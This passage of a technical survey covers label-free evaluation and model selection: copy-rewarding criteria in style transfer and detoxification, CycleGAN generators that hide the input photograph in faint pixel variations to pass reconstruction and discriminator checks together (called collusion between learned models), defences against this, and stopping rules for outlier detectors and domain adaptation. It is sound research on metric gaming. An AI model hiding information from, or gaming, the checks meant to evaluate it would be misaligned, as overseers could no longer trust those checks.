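The criterion would reject a system that copied everything. Such a system scores 0.10 better than the joint system on similarity but 1.48 worse on entropy, so it would score better overall only if similarity had about 15 times the weight of entropy.

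Partial copying is harder to reject. The self-supervised system returned 12% of the sentences unchanged and altered the style much less than the joint system did, yet it scored better on both B and H, so no choice of weights would reverse the order. In German, the self-supervised system left 1,913 of 9,488 sentences unchanged and again did better on both measures, although the classifier could separate its output from original German with 76.0% accuracy, compared with 61.3% for the joint system's output. Jalota and colleagues used the criterion to choose checkpoints within a run, where the differences in copying may be smaller. These results are a warning against using it to choose between methods.

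They attribute the self-supervised systems' higher BERTScores to the unchanged outputs, but these explain only a small part of the difference for English. If each unchanged sentence scores 1, the other sentences average 0.93 for the self-supervised system and 0.90 for the joint one. Near-copies may account for some of the remaining difference.

The criterion also favours bland output. Unlike the 2019 criterion of Artetxe and colleagues, it doesn't compare the output's entropy with that of real text, so lower entropy always improves the score. Both systems' outputs are much more predictable than the human translations and use a less varied vocabulary than original English. One version of the joint system changed "the Copenhagen criteria must be met" to "these must be taken into account", losing the name. The paper doesn't report the perplexity of original English, but if that perplexity is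 close to that of the translations, a perfect human rewrite would score worse than the machine output.

### Combining the scores sentence by sentence

Neither similarity nor entropy directly tests whether the style has changed. *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation* (Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer, 2020) tests this with a fixed classifier, and also measures similarity and fluency. To show that the way these scores are combined matters, the paper uses a deliberately useless system that copies 40% of its inputs and outputs random sentences in the target style for the rest. The table shows results for changing between formal and informal English.

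| System | Style accuracy | Similarity | Fluency | Geometric mean of the three averages | Average of sentence-level products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies everything | 5.2 | 80.1 | 88.4 | 33.3 | 4.2 |
| Copies or answers at random | 58.9 | 38.9 | 89.1 | 58.9 | 7.3 |
| He and colleagues | 78.0 | 47.7 | 53.7 | 58.5 | 18.6 |
| Krishna and colleagues | 67.7 | 72.5 | 90.4 | 76.3 | 45.5 |

The useless system narrowly beats the system of He and colleagues, whose objective the previous section described, on the geometric mean. Its copies raise average similarity and its random sentences raise average style accuracy, but hardly any output does well on both. Multiplying the three scores for each sentence before averaging reveals this. Only three of the 23 earlier papers that Krishna and colleagues surveyed combined absolute scores at the sentence level.

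They measured similarity against reference rewrites in this test. In a later one they compared the output with the input, which requires no references. Copying the input scored 100 for similarity and 0.0 overall in that test. Training the style classifier requires only a record of which collection each sentence came from.

Jalota and colleagues could have added their classifier to the stopping rule in the same way. The classifier would have missed some copies, since it classed 1,816 of the 10,304 unchanged translations as original English. They would also have needed a different classifier for the final test, because a system chosen for its success with one classifier may score well only because of that classifier's mistakes.

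### Unchanged sentences in detoxification contests

Recent competitions in detoxification, the task of rewriting abusive sentences politely, include a system that copies its input as a standard baseline. PAN's *Multilingual Text Detoxification (TextDetox) 2025* calls this baseline Duplicate. The competition's main score multiplies style accuracy, similarity and fluency.

*Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora* (2024) includes a baseline called Duplicate, which copies its input unchanged. Duplicate had perfect similarity by definition, but its overall score averaged 0.126 across nine languages, ranging from 0.032 to 0.294. A perfect toxicity classifier would have reduced all of these scores to about 0, so a high score for copying is a sign that the classifier misses abuse in that language.

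The 2025 contest weighted similarity to the input at 40% and similarity to a human rewrite at 60%, which reduces the reward for copying but requires labels. It also compared each output's toxicity with that of human rewrites. *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (Dang and D'Elia, 2025) gives the formula for this comparison with the inequality reversed, which would give extra credit to outputs more toxic than the references. The paper's text describes the opposite, so this is probably a misprint.

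Dang and D'Elia also removed identical and nearly identical pairs from their training data. Their system came first in the automatic ranking, but fell to third in both language groups when the organisers replaced the style and similarity models with a language model trained on human preferences. This language model scored their French output at 0.889 and the human rewrites at 0.724. Using the same model to score every checkpoint makes the scores comparable, but they can still differ from human judgements.

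For the human ratings described in *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (2025), annotators saw the original and the output in random order and chose the more toxic one, or neither. An output identical to the original can't be rated less toxic this way.

*The Copy Ceiling* (2026) applies a similar comparison to a related task, in which a language model answers from a supplied text. The paper scores the answer by how many of the expected items it contains, then subtracts the score for returning the supplied text word for word. The model scored lower than copying did, even with a scoring method that accepts paraphrases.

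## Image translators that hide the input in the output

An unsupervised image translator learns from two unmatched collections of pictures to turn one kind into the other, such as aerial photographs into street maps. A program can detect when a text system copies its input by counting the copied words, but an image translator can produce a normal-looking map that stores the photograph in variations too faint to see. Researchers call this hiding, or steganography, and as with "gaming", the word doesn't imply intent.

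### Two generators and two discriminators

The best-known method is CycleGAN, which Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*. It trains four networks together. Generator G turns a photograph x into a map, and generator F turns a map y into a photograph. Discriminator D_Y estimates the probability that an image is a real map rather than an output of G, and D_X does the same for photographs. The adversarial loss for maps is

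average of log D_Y(y) over real maps + average of log(1 − D_Y(G(x))) over photographs

The program adjusts D_Y to raise this quantity and G to lower it. The cycle-consistency loss measures the round trip:

L_cyc = average of |F(G(x)) − x| over photographs + average of |G(F(y)) − y| over maps

Here |·| is the total difference in pixel values. The full objective adds the two adversarial losses to λ × L_cyc, with λ = 10. This objective resembles the 2019 translation criterion of Artetxe and colleagues, but uses discriminators instead of language models.

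The cycle loss and the discriminators each exclude a degenerate solution that the other allows. Zhu and colleagues tested this on a system that turned street photographs into maps labelling each pixel as road, car, tree and so on. They measured intersection over union (IoU), the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by the total area they cover. The average IoU over classes was 0.02 with the cycle loss alone, which allows copying, and 0.07 with the discriminators alone, when the system drew the same label map for every photograph. Using both gave 0.16, compared with 0.32 for a system trained on matched pairs. Even the full system sometimes swapped the labels for trees and buildings, an invertible code like those described for text.

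Zhu and colleagues trained every model for a fixed 200 epochs instead of using a validation score to decide when to stop. They lowered the learning rate to zero over the last 100 epochs.

### Roof details that the map did not show

They also noticed that aerial photographs often came back almost unchanged, although a map contains far less information than a photograph. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (2017), Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler investigated how this was possible. They trained a CycleGAN for 500 epochs on about 1,000 photographs and 1,000 maps, then gave it new photographs. One showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The generated map was plain grey there, yet F restored the dots exactly.

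Amplifying the local contrast of a generated map revealed a fine texture in areas that had looked empty, which a real map did not have. When random noise was added to the generated maps of 50 photographs, the change in the reconstructions was already close to its maximum at a standard deviation of 3/256, or three of the 256 brightness levels, which is too little to see. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, also destroyed the reconstruction. Smoother noise, which shifted neighbouring pixels together, had little effect. F therefore relied mostly on fine pixel-to-pixel variation rather than the visible shapes.

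A signal this faint can still hold a lot of information. A 256 × 256-pixel colour image has 196,608 colour values. If G could raise each value by one level, lower it by one level or leave it unchanged, it could store 196,608 × log₂ 3 ≈ 312,000 bits, or 39 kilobytes, which is usually more than a good-quality JPEG of a photograph that size needs.

In another test, Chu and colleagues pasted a tree onto a grass field in two places and recorded how each tree changed the generated map. Adding both changes to the original map produced a photograph with both trees. But when they added one of the changes to the map of a different area, a tree did not always appear.

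Finally, they searched for a map that would make F produce a photograph of their choice. They could start from almost any map and succeed with changes too small to see. The necessary changes shrank as training went on, which suggests that F was becoming better at reading faint signals. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of unexpected results in machine learning, classify the case as collusion between learned models. The case also matters for deciding when to stop training, because longer training can improve the cycle loss by improving the hidden code.

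### Passing the tests of appearance and reconstruction together

Open copying passes the reconstruction test but fails the discriminator's test of appearance. Hidden encoding passes both:

| What G produces | Looks like a map | F recovers the photograph | Looks like the photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary map | Yes | Roughly | No |
| A copy of the photograph | No | Exactly | Yes |
| A map with a hidden signal | Yes | Almost exactly | No |

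A penalty on visible similarity to the input, like the overlap penalty for text, would reject a visible copy but not a hidden signal. If the signal changes each pixel by at most three of 256 levels, it changes the average pixel difference between map and photograph by at most about 1% of the scale, so the penalty is almost the same with or without it.

A hidden signal can even give a lower cycle loss than an ordinary map. Suppose half of all roofs have a brightness of 0.3 and half 0.7, and the map shows every roof in the same grey. If F gives every roof the same brightness, its average error on roofs is at least 0.2, or a loss of at least 2 when weighted by λ = 10. With a hidden signal, the error can be 0. A patience rule based on the cycle loss would therefore select checkpoints that hide more. The adversarial loss is no better for comparing checkpoints, because the discriminators change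 throughout training.

CycleGAN is also more prone to hiding the input than back-translation, which keeps the first translation fixed while training the model that translates it back. Pixel values, unlike words, can change by tiny amounts, so the gradient of CycleGAN's cycle loss passes through the second generator, F, to the first, G. Each update can directly make G's output easier for F to decode.

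The discriminator could in principle learn to recognise the faint texture. Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019) suggest in *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs* that this is hard because the discriminator is never given both a real and a generated map of the same place.

### Adding noise, or guessing which image is the reconstruction

Bashkirova and colleagues tested two defences. The first adds random noise to the map before F translates it back, so the cycle loss for photographs becomes

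average of |F(G(x) + noise) − x|

The noise scrambles a faint signal but leaves roads and buildings visible, so the translator G gains little from hiding information in one. The researchers used the weakest noise at which the reconstructions lost details that a map cannot show, such as road texture. For two of their datasets, this was about eight brightness levels. A developer can choose the noise level without labels by looking at the reconstructions.

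The other defence is a guess discriminator, which receives a photograph and its reconstruction in random order and learns to tell which is the reconstruction, while the generators learn to make it fail. Bashkirova and colleagues reasoned that comparing two versions of the same scene would make signs of hiding easier to detect. But the loss doesn't rule out hiding by itself. If a generator hid enough information to reconstruct the photograph exactly, the two images would be identical and the guess discriminator could do no better than chance.

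They used 10,000 frames from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, with label maps, and about 2,200 aerial photographs with street maps. The correct pairs served only for evaluation. Besides IoU, they calculated two measures of hiding that don't need matched pairs:

- The honesty gap is the increase in reconstruction error when a program replaces each colour in the generated map with the nearest colour that real maps use. A large gap means that F relied on slight variations in colour. The printed formula compares the reconstructed photograph with the true map instead of the original photograph, which is probably a misprint.
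- Noise sensitivity is the change in the reconstruction when random noise is added to the map, combined over a range of noise strengths.

The table also includes UNIT and MUNIT, two other image translators, and pix2pix, which trains on matched pairs. Lower scores are better on both measures of hiding.

| System | Game: IoU | Game: honesty gap | Game: noise sensitivity | Maps: IoU | Maps: honesty gap | Maps: noise sensitivity |
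|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 0.157 | 27.4 | 447 | 0.175 | 21.8 | 251 |
| CycleGAN with noise | 0.167 | 9.2 | 94 | 0.187 | 12.3 | 222 |
| CycleGAN with guessing | 0.169 | 11.4 | 213 | 0.184 | 7.5 | 235 |
| UNIT | 0.044 | 6.4 | 362 | 0.153 | 19.6 | 528 |
| MUNIT with cycle loss | 0.084 | 2.5 | 245 | 0.094 | 21.4 | 687 |
| pix2pix | 0.337 | – | – | 0.234 | – | – |

Both defences greatly reduced the honesty gap, but IoU rose by only about 0.01. On the game frames, CycleGAN's IoU remained half that of pix2pix. Hiding the input in the output was therefore only a small part of why CycleGAN scored lower than pix2pix.

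The honesty gap would also be a poor way to choose between systems. On the game frames, MUNIT had the smallest gap, but its IoU was about half of CycleGAN's. A small gap shows that F relies on the visible colours of the map, but those colours may still be wrong. For example, the guessing system labelled a green and white truck as vegetation and building, then turned the labels back into something roughly like the truck.

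The comparison doesn't isolate the guess discriminator's effect either, because the cycle weights also differed, and a lower weight itself reduces the reward for hiding the input. CycleGAN used a weight of 10 in both directions, while the guessing system used 1.5 and 1 on the game frames, and 1 and 2 on the street maps. Even so, the guessing system still encoded road markings invisibly. The noise defence kept the weight of 10 on the street maps, so its results there are cleaner evidence.

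On a third dataset, Bashkirova and colleagues translated images of one computer-generated actor into images of another performing the same actions. Neither set of images contains much more information than the other, yet CycleGAN was still sensitive to noise. An imbalance in information therefore encourages hiding but isn't necessary for it. Adding noise during training reduced the sensitivity from 6.5 to 1.1 and the mean squared error of the translations from 32.5 to 22.2.

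### Reconstruction scores that barely moved

In *Improving Performance of Semantic Segmentation CycleGANs by Noise Injection*, Löhdefink and Fingscheidt (2022) show that the reconstruction score is a poor guide to the quality of the translation. Their system turns street photographs into label maps and back. It also trains on correct label maps, so it isn't unsupervised, but they could compare the reconstruction score with a score for the translation. During training, they disturbed the generated label map, either with random noise or by rounding each pixel's class scores to a few fixed levels. The reconstruction score is PSNR, in decibels, which measures how closely the final photograph matches the original. Higher is better.

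| Disturbance in training | IoU of the label map | PSNR of the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.4% | 25.37 |
| Rounding to 16 levels | 43.3% | 25.54 |
| Rounding to 8 levels | 42.9% | 24.48 |
| Rounding to 4 levels | 45.1% | 25.30 |
| Rounding to 2 levels | 7.7% | 24.38 |
| Random noise, as strong as rounding to 4 levels | 38.9% | 23.44 |

With two levels, the label maps became nearly worthless, but PSNR was only one decibel lower than in the undisturbed system and higher than in the system with random noise. Ranking these systems by reconstruction would therefore put the failed two-level system above the working system with random noise.

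Löhdefink and Fingscheidt say that rounding to four levels helps because it creates an information bottleneck that prevents hidden signals. This is doubtful, because each pixel has 20 class scores, so four levels leave room for 40 bits per pixel, more than the 24 in an uncompressed colour photograph. Even two levels leave room for 20. Rounding may still have made a hidden code harder to learn.

In *Focus on Content not Noise*, Utz, Weise and colleagues (2023) used CycleGAN to make training data for a program that outlines cell nuclei. G turned masks of random ellipses into artificial microscope images. One image contained a single visible nucleus, but F restored almost the entire mask from it. The discriminator was unlikely to reject this image, because a microscope image with few nuclei still looks real.

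Their remedy removes the finest half of the image's detail before the image is translated back. They compared it with adding noise and with the method in *Reducing Steganography In Cycle-consistency GANs* (Porav, Musat and Newman, 2019), which puts a denoising network between the two generators. For each method, they trained a program to outline nuclei in the generated images, then tested it on real images with expert labels. F1 combines the share of nuclei found with the share of detections that were correct. The two columns show F1 when a match requires an IoU of at least 0.5 and at least 0.75.

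| Method | F1 at 0.5 | F1 at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 68.6 | 43.3 |
| Removing fine detail | 74.0 | 67.4 |
| Denoising network | 74.7 | 62.4 |
| Added noise | 50.3 | 44.5 |

The figures are averages over three runs. With added noise, the standard deviation at the 0.5 threshold was 37, so at least one run must have scored below 30. A defence that stops the translator from hiding the input can evidently also make training unstable.

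With fine detail removed, G still left out some of the nuclei in the original mask, but F no longer restored them. The mask after the round trip therefore matched the image, and Utz and colleagues could use it as the label. This would not help someone who needed the first translation to be complete, for example to make a map that shows every road.

### Why the identity loss doesn't prevent hiding

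CycleGAN has an optional identity loss, which asks each generator to leave images alone when they already belong to its target collection:

L_identity = average of |G(y) − y| over maps + average of |F(x) − x| over photographs

Zhu and colleagues added an identity loss when turning Monet's paintings into photographs. Without it, the generator often turned daytime paintings into sunset photographs, because neither the discriminators nor the cycle loss penalised the change in tint. The identity loss penalises the generator for changing the colours of a real photograph, which discourages it from shifting the colours of every image.

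But the loss doesn't include G's translation of a photograph, where the hiding takes place. G can return real maps unchanged and still hide photographs in the maps it generates, because it can easily distinguish the two kinds of input. F can likewise leave real photographs unchanged and decode hidden signals only in maps. All the terms that involve G(y) and F(x) are then 0, and the hidden code remains intact.

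The identity loss discourages some visible codes. Moriakov and colleagues trained CycleGANs to convert between two types of brain scan, then mirrored the outputs left to right, which makes them wrong but hardly changes how realistic they look. Without an identity loss, the total loss was 0.83 for the normal outputs and 1.01 for the mirrored ones. With an identity weight of 10, the losses were 0.46 and 2.31. The normal translations improved only slightly, from a PSNR of 23.8 to 24.6 in one direction, and PSNR fell to 24.0 at a weight of 20.

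A large weight on the identity loss is also unsuitable when the two collections look very different, because it pushes the translator to change images too little. Moriakov and colleagues therefore advise against using CycleGAN for such translations in critical uses like medical imaging, even with this loss.

### Giving the extra information its own channel

Chu and colleagues suggested adding a fourth channel to the map's three colour channels, to hold the information a map can't show. Wu, Chen and colleagues developed a related idea in *StegoGAN* (2024), training on aerial photographs and French maps with printed place names. A CycleGAN can turn such a map into a normal-looking photograph and then restore the correct names, which it must have hidden in the photograph. When it starts from a real photograph, it tends to invent names, because the discriminator is more likely to reject maps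 without them.

StegoGAN separates each map's internal features into those that have a counterpart in photographs and those that don't. The features without a counterpart bypass the generated photograph and go directly to the generator that rebuilds the map. Wu and colleagues also added low noise, which disrupts any remaining hidden signal, even though they kept the identity loss with a weight of 0.5.

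StegoGAN was tested on 900 photographs with matching maps that had no place names, so any lettering in the output was an error. Its root-mean-square pixel error was 22.5, compared with 27.0 for CycleGAN and 30.5 for CUT, which replaces CycleGAN's round trip with a loss that compares corresponding parts of the input and output. StegoGAN needs no labels for the place names, but it assumes that most features have a counterpart in the other set of images.

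Developers still use CycleGAN for virtual staining, which predicts how a tissue sample would look after a different chemical treatment. *An Example for Domain Adaptation Using CycleGAN* (2026) calls it the most common choice for adapting images without matched pairs, and uses it partly because the cycle loss preserves structure. It also notes that CUT often hallucinates less and preserves tissue structure better. *Semi-Supervised Virtual Staining via Morphology Preservation and Histopathological Realism Constraints* (2026) warns that both methods can produce a realistic stain without putting the biological marker in the right place. Neither a discriminator nor the cycle loss can reliably detect that error, so developers need at least some samples that a laboratory has actually stained.

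## Stopping outlier detectors and domain-adapted classifiers without labels

To decide when to stop training an outlier detector or a classifier, developers measure how the model's losses, gradients or predictions vary across the unlabelled data. They can't judge these models by reconstructing each record and comparing it with the original, because they can't recover the record from an outlier score or a predicted class.

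### When a detector starts fitting the outliers

Outlier detection means finding the few unusual records in a dataset, such as fraudulent payments. An autoencoder, a simple neural detector, learns to reproduce each record after passing it through a hidden layer. Training minimizes the reconstruction error, which also serves as the outlier score because unusual records should be harder to reproduce.

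If the training data contain outliers, the network usually fits the normal records first, because they are numerous and alike. With more training it learns to reproduce the outliers too, and the difference in error between the two groups shrinks. The average loss falls throughout, but developers with labels can see detection getting worse from the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen outlier gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal record. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

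### EntropyStop: how unevenly the loss is spread

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *EntropyStop*, proposed stopping when the loss is most concentrated on a few records. If f_i is the loss on record i, they compute each record's share of the total,

u_i = f_i / (sum of all f),

and then the loss entropy,

H = −Σ u_i ln u_i.

H is highest when every record has the same loss. In an invented example, a dataset has nine normal records and one outlier:

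| Stage of training | Loss on each normal record | Loss on the outlier | Average loss | Loss entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.30 |
| Middle | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 1.79 |
| End | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 2.30 |

The loss entropy is lowest in the middle of training, when the outlier stands out, while the average loss is lowest at the end, when the detector can no longer distinguish the outlier from the rest.

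The algorithm has five steps:

1. The program draws up to 1,024 records at random and keeps them as a fixed evaluation set.
2. After every training step, it computes the loss entropy on this set.
3. It adds up all the rises and falls in entropy since the best checkpoint so far.
4. If the entropy has reached a new low, and the net fall is more than a tenth of that total movement, the program saves a new best checkpoint.
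5. After 100 steps without a new best, it stops and returns to the saved checkpoint.

The fourth step prevents the program from choosing a low point that is only part of a random fluctuation.

The method assumes inlier priority, meaning that outliers have a higher average loss than normal records. Under this and several other assumptions, Huang and colleagues prove that when the AUC rises, the loss entropy falls with a probability above one half, which is a modest guarantee. The entropy would also be close to its minimum if a network perfectly reproduced every record except one, even if that record were normal.

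Most of the evidence therefore comes from experiments. Huang and colleagues used 47 tabular datasets from the standard ADBench collection, with between 80 and 619,326 records and between 0.03% and 40% outliers. Training an autoencoder for the full 250 epochs gave an average AUC of 0.741, and EntropyStop raised it to 0.768. Two methods that combine many autoencoders scored 0.728 and 0.736. EntropyStop took 7.7% of the full training time on average, and on some large datasets it stopped before the end of the first epoch.

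Although the AUC rose on average, it fell on 15 of the 47 datasets. It rose on 31 and stayed the same on one. On a wine dataset it rose from 0.608 to 0.807, but on a glass dataset it fell from 0.788 to 0.707.

Huang and colleagues also tested several other neural detectors, comparing each one's chosen checkpoint with its best checkpoint according to labels. The table gives the average AUC for three of these detectors.

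| Detector | Trained to the end | EntropyStop | Best checkpoint by labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RDP | 0.735 | 0.754 | 0.798 |
| NeuTraL | 0.693 | 0.701 | 0.758 |
| Deep SVDD | 0.637 | 0.679 | 0.747 |

EntropyStop achieved between 12% and 38% of the possible gain. The values in the last column are somewhat too high because the same labels were used both to choose and to score the checkpoint. Even so, much of the benefit of stopping at the right time required labels.

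Loss entropy and AUC had a strong negative correlation on more than half of the datasets. On the others, the correlation was weak or positive, though this sometimes did no harm. On the campaign dataset, for example, the correlation was +0.92, but AUC stayed between 0.732 and 0.752, so almost any stopping point would have worked.

Other failures came from unusual normal records that had a higher loss than the average outlier. ALOI, a dataset of image features, always had more than 13 such records for each labelled outlier, so the entropy mostly reflected how the network treated these records. Huang and colleagues suggest that a few labelled outliers could show whether a detector's definition of an outlier fits the data.

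### GradStop: whether the gradients agree

Several of the same researchers developed a different rule in *GradStop* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024). They argue that loss entropy ignores how training produces the gap between normal records and outliers. They look at the direction in which each record's gradient pushes the parameters. Normal records resemble one another, so their gradients should point in similar directions, while outliers' gradients should partly cancel out.

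With the settings for an autoencoder, the procedure is:

1. The program draws a fixed batch of 400 records.
2. Every ten epochs, it computes each record's gradient. It selects the 20 largest gradients, which are more likely to belong to outliers, and the 20 smallest, which are more likely to belong to normal records.
3. For each group it computes the cohesion, which is the length of the summed gradients divided by the sum of their lengths. This is 1 if they all point the same way and 0 if they cancel out.
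4. It subtracts the cohesion of the large gradients from that of the small ones. Training continues while the difference is above 0.05 or rising, or too close to zero to interpret. After 20 epochs in which none of these holds, the program stops and returns to the last checkpoint that passed.
5. It also measures the angle between the summed gradients of the two groups. If this averages more than 90 degrees over the first 20 epochs, the program discards the training and returns to the untrained network.

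Even an untrained autoencoder can make larger errors on extreme records than on ordinary ones, and on some datasets training only reduces this gap.

Zhang and colleagues tested GradStop on the same 47 datasets, reducing the larger ones to 10,000 records. A VAE is an autoencoder that restricts its internal representation.

| Detector | Trained to the end | EntropyStop | GradStop | Datasets improved by GradStop |
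|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.758 | 0.769 | 0.775 | 24 of 47 |
| Deep SVDD | 0.502 | 0.510 | 0.648 | 38 of 47 |
| RDP | 0.742 | 0.744 | 0.747 | 22 of 47 |
| VAE | 0.746 | 0.746 | 0.747 | 17 of 47 |

The large gain for Deep SVDD started from a detector that was no better than chance. In the EntropyStop experiments, Deep SVDD reached 0.637 without early stopping, so the size of the gain depends heavily on the training setup. RDP and VAE gained little because their restrictions already prevent most of the decline. Isolation Forest, an older method without a neural network, scored 0.762, close to the autoencoder with GradStop.

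Most of the autoencoder's improvement came from discarding training. When Zhang and colleagues turned off the angle test, the average AUC was 0.760, hardly more than the 0.758 from training to the end. The angle test also made mistakes, such as rejecting training that was helping on a dataset called backdoor.

The default settings gave the highest AUC of those the paper lists. In a grid search, average AUC ranged from 0.756 to 0.765 across settings, so a worse choice could remove most of the gain. The search used labels from the same datasets, and the thresholds differ between detectors, so a developer would need labels to repeat the search for a new kind of detector.

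Some recent work removes suspected outliers from the training data instead of choosing when to stop. *Kurtosis-Guided Denoising Score Matching for Tabular Anomaly Detection* (2026) uses a slowly updated copy of the model to filter out suspect records during training. The method had the best F1 and area under the precision-recall curve of 14 methods on 57 ADBench datasets. *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) cleans the training set before training begins. Such methods make the stopping time less critical, but they still have to identify suspect records without labels.

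### Confidence as a score for a classifier

In unsupervised domain adaptation, developers have labelled data from one source and want a classifier that works on unlabelled data from another. For example, they may have labelled photographs but need to classify drawings. Researchers call the labelled collection the source domain and the unlabelled one the target domain. The usual training loss is

classification loss on the source + λ × adaptation loss,

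where the adaptation loss typically makes the model represent the two domains in similar ways. Developers must choose both the weight λ and the checkpoint.

Accuracy on held-out source data is an obvious criterion, but it can favour a model with λ = 0, which has not adapted at all. Morerio, Cavazza and Murino (2017), in *Minimal-Entropy Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation*, instead used the entropy of the predictions on target data. For one example with class probabilities p_1, p_2 and so on, this is

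H(p) = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c.

The entropy is 0 when the model is certain and, with two classes, 1 bit when it gives each a probability of ½. Developers average the entropy over the target examples and choose the model with the lowest average. This makes sense if a model suited to the new data is also confident in its predictions on that data.

But a model can be confident and wrong. Suppose the target data are 50 cats and 50 dogs. One classifier assigns 90% probability to each of its answers and gets 45 of each animal right. Another assigns 100% probability to "cat" every time. Its entropy is 0, the best possible value, although it is right only half the time.

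A common repair is to reward variety across the whole dataset. The InfoMax score is

H(average prediction) − average of H(p),

with higher values better. For the model that only predicts cats, the average prediction is also "cat", so both terms are 0. Batch nuclear-norm maximisation (BNM) has a similar effect. It arranges the predictions in a table with a row for each example and a column for each class, then adds up the table's singular values, which are large when the predictions are both confident and varied.

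| Classifier | Accuracy | Average entropy (lower is better) | InfoMax (higher is better) | Nuclear norm (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% sure, mostly right | 90% | 0.47 | 0.53 | 12.7 |
| Calls everything a cat | 50% | 0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| Calls cats dogs and dogs cats, with certainty | 0% | 0 | 1 | 14.1 |

Both repairs reject the model that gives every input the same answer, but they give their highest scores to the model that swaps the classes. This is the same kind of error as swapping "four" and "eight" in translation. Labelled source data make a complete swap unlikely, because the model has seen correctly labelled cats, but neither score rules it out.

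The diversity term can also penalise a correct model when the classes are unequal in size. If the target data are 90 cats and 10 dogs, a classifier that labels every image correctly with full confidence has an InfoMax score of 0.47. An equally confident classifier that mislabels 40 of the cats as dogs scores 1, because it predicts equal numbers of each, although its accuracy is 60%.

### Looking at the neighbours

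In *Tune it the Right Way*, Saito, Kim and colleagues (2021) made prediction entropy fail in a small two-class experiment. The source data formed two separate clusters, but the target data belonged to only one of the classes. The adaptation method DANN matched the target to the whole source, which spread the target points over both clusters. The adapted model misclassified many of them with high confidence, and prediction entropy ranked it above a model that had not been adapted.

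The same thing happened with real images when the target lacked some of the source classes. The DANN model with the lowest prediction entropy had an accuracy of 35.1%, while the one selected using soft neighbourhood density, the paper's own score, had an accuracy of 70.8%.

This score rewards models that place each target example close to many others. It is calculated in four steps:

1. Scale each example's vector of class probabilities to length 1.
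2. Compute the similarity S_ij between every pair of examples, as the product of their vectors.
3. Turn the similarities of example i into weights P_ij = exp(S_ij/0.05) / Σ exp(S_ik/0.05), leaving out the example itself. Dividing by 0.05 makes the weight of distant examples almost zero.
4. Compute the entropy of each example's weights and average over all examples.

High entropy is good here because it means an example has many equally close neighbours. If a model splits a natural group into several small clusters, each example has fewer close neighbours and the score falls.

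Saito and colleagues tested several scores on four adaptation methods, using each score to choose both a setting and a checkpoint. The table shows the chosen models' average accuracy, first when both domains had the same classes and then when the target domain lacked some.

| How the model was chosen | Same classes | Some classes missing |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on labelled source data | 71.1% | 62.7% |
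| Prediction entropy | 71.9% | 60.1% |
| Soft neighbourhood density | 74.3% | 66.0% |
| Target labels | 75.5% | 67.3% |
| Worst available model | 66.4% | 50.7% |

Soft neighbourhood density came within 1.3 points of selection with labels in both cases. However, it does not prevent the selection of a model that calls every animal a cat. In the example with 100 animals, that model scores higher, at ln 99 = 4.60, because each animal has 99 identical neighbours. The mostly correct classifier gives each animal 49 close neighbours and scores about ln 49 = 3.89.

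Saito and colleagues recognised this problem and thought that checking the loss on source data would usually prevent it. To test the limits of their score, they trained networks to classify source examples correctly while putting every target example in one class. Source accuracy did not fall, and none of the scores they tested, including their own, identified the unadapted network as the best.

### A million checkpoints

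Soft neighbourhood density fared much worse in the largest comparison, *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2022). Musgrave and colleagues trained ten adaptation methods with 100 random settings each, on 31 pairs of image domains. They saved 20 checkpoints per run, a million in all, and scored them with eight kinds of label-free criteria, or validators.

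They measured how well each validator's ranking of checkpoints matched the ranking by true target accuracy. They gave the most weight to checkpoints near the top of either ranking, because an ordinary rank correlation can be high even when the validator's top choice is poor.

Soft neighbourhood density was consistently the worst validator. The range of candidates may explain the difference from the earlier results. Saito and colleagues tried four or five values of one setting for each method, while Musgrave and colleagues varied the learning rate and several loss weights widely. A wide search probably produces more models that group the target examples tightly but wrongly.

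No validator was best for every dataset and method. BNM worked best on the datasets where source accuracy worked poorly, but source accuracy was best for six of the ten methods. A third new validator, ClassAMI, was best for three others. It clusters the model's internal representations and checks whether the clusters match the predicted classes.

Even with the best validator for each method, the chosen models were on average 1.7 to 6.3 points less accurate than models chosen with target labels. In some cases, this loss cancelled the entire benefit of adaptation. On the 12 DomainNet tasks, which transfer between photographs, paintings, sketches and clip art, selecting by source accuracy almost always led to the unadapted model for six methods. DANN, for example, could reach 53.8% accuracy from clip art to photographs, but the model selected by source accuracy reached only 44.1%.

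The validators failed most badly on handwritten digits with changed backgrounds. The unadapted model was 57.6% accurate. Training with the BNM objective could raise this to 63.3%, but the models selected using ClassAMI averaged 24.8%. A developer who followed the general recommendation would have done far better to keep the unadapted model.

Choosing models with target labels can also distort comparisons between methods. In Saito and colleagues' test on street scenes, one method beat another by 3.2 points when models were selected using labels, but by only 0.7 when they were selected using soft neighbourhood density. *Diffusion-Driven Progressive Target Manipulation for Source-Free Domain Adaptation* (2025) selects its own models by nuclear norm, without labels, but notes that all the competing methods still report their best accuracy according to target labels.

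The details of a validator are also easy to get wrong. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (2025) describes choosing the model with the lowest nuclear norm, the reverse of the rule Musgrave and colleagues used. Taken literally, this rule would favour undecided models. In the cats-and-dogs example, a classifier that gave every animal a probability of ½ for each class would have a norm of only 7.1 and would be chosen.

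### Choosing the model that agrees with the others

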